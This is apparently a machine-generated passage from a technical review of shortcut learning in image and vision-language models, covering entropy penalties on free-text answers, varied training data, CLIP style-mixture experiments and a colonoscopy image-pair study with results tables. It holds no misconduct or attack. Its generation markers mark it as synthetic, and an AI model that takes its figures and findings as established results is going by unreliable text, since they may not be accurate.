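There are also many shortcuts, and they are unnamed. SpurLens could help by naming cues and sorting images by whether they contain each cue. But it would have to do this for each object, and it can find only cues that GPT-4 proposes and the detector recognises.

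Most of the penalties are also hard to apply to free-text answers, because they assume a fixed list of classes. A language model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a model always answers that an image contains a polyp, but is equally likely to begin with "Yes" or "There", its first token has an entropy of 1 bit even though the meaning of its answer never varies. An entropy penalty on tokens would therefore act partly on the choice of wording. CaMIB's uniformity loss would be even harder to apply, since equal probabilities for every token produce gibberish rather than an uninformative answer. Restricting training to yes/no questions avoids these problems, but any benefit might not carry over to longer answers.

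Using a larger encoder also does not make a learned instrument independent of the confounder.

### Varied data instead of a penalty

Varied training data can weaken a shortcut without any penalty. In the words-and-smile example, if 20% of the training clips came from sites where the smile agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the smile would agree with the label in 70% of all training clips, less often than the words do. ERM would then predict from the words whenever the two conflict and score 75% in the test. The smile would still affect its confidence, so some reliance would remain. Adding clips from sites where the smile is as reliable as before would not help.

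*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) concluded that CLIP is robust almost entirely because its training data is varied, not because it learns from language. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) examined this more closely by training CLIP models on controlled mixtures of photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles, keeping the dataset size roughly constant. The table shows each model's accuracy on the same sketches.

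| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| All styles, with sketches of other classes in the test's list of options | 28.1% |
| All styles, with sketches of classes outside that list | 36.9% |
| All styles, with sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on a variety of styles helped even without any sketches, but it closed less than half of the gap between the first and last rows. Accuracy on very simple line drawings stayed poor even after training on all the other styles.

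The third row shows how extra data can introduce a new shortcut. If the training sketches show only some of the classes, a model can learn that a sketch is likely to belong to one of those classes, which is wrong for all of the test sketches. Kempf and colleagues tested this explanation by training on sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose by 8.8 points. Accuracy therefore depends on which combinations of class and style the data contains, as well as on the number of styles. These experiments kept CLIP's usual training loss, so they don't show how much a penalty would add.

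Gurram and colleagues compared training on targeted image edits with training on additional unedited images. They trained four versions of Qwen3.5-4B, one run each: with the edited images, with pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, with both, and with neither. They then tested all four on unedited pairs.

| Training data added | Gap on unedited pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.21 |
| Edited images | 0.22 |
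| Unedited pairs | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.51 |

The unedited pairs accounted for essentially all of the improvement on real frames. The pattern was reversed on the edited test images, where the version trained on both kinds had a gap of 0.74 and the version trained only on unedited pairs had a gap of 0.26. A later model, trained on both kinds and extra chest X-rays, had a gap of 0.61 on colonoscopy pairs from a hospital outside its training data. On the same pairs, MedScope-4B had a gap of 0.42 and Gemini 4 Argon had a gap of 0.53, which is too close to the later model's to establish a difference.
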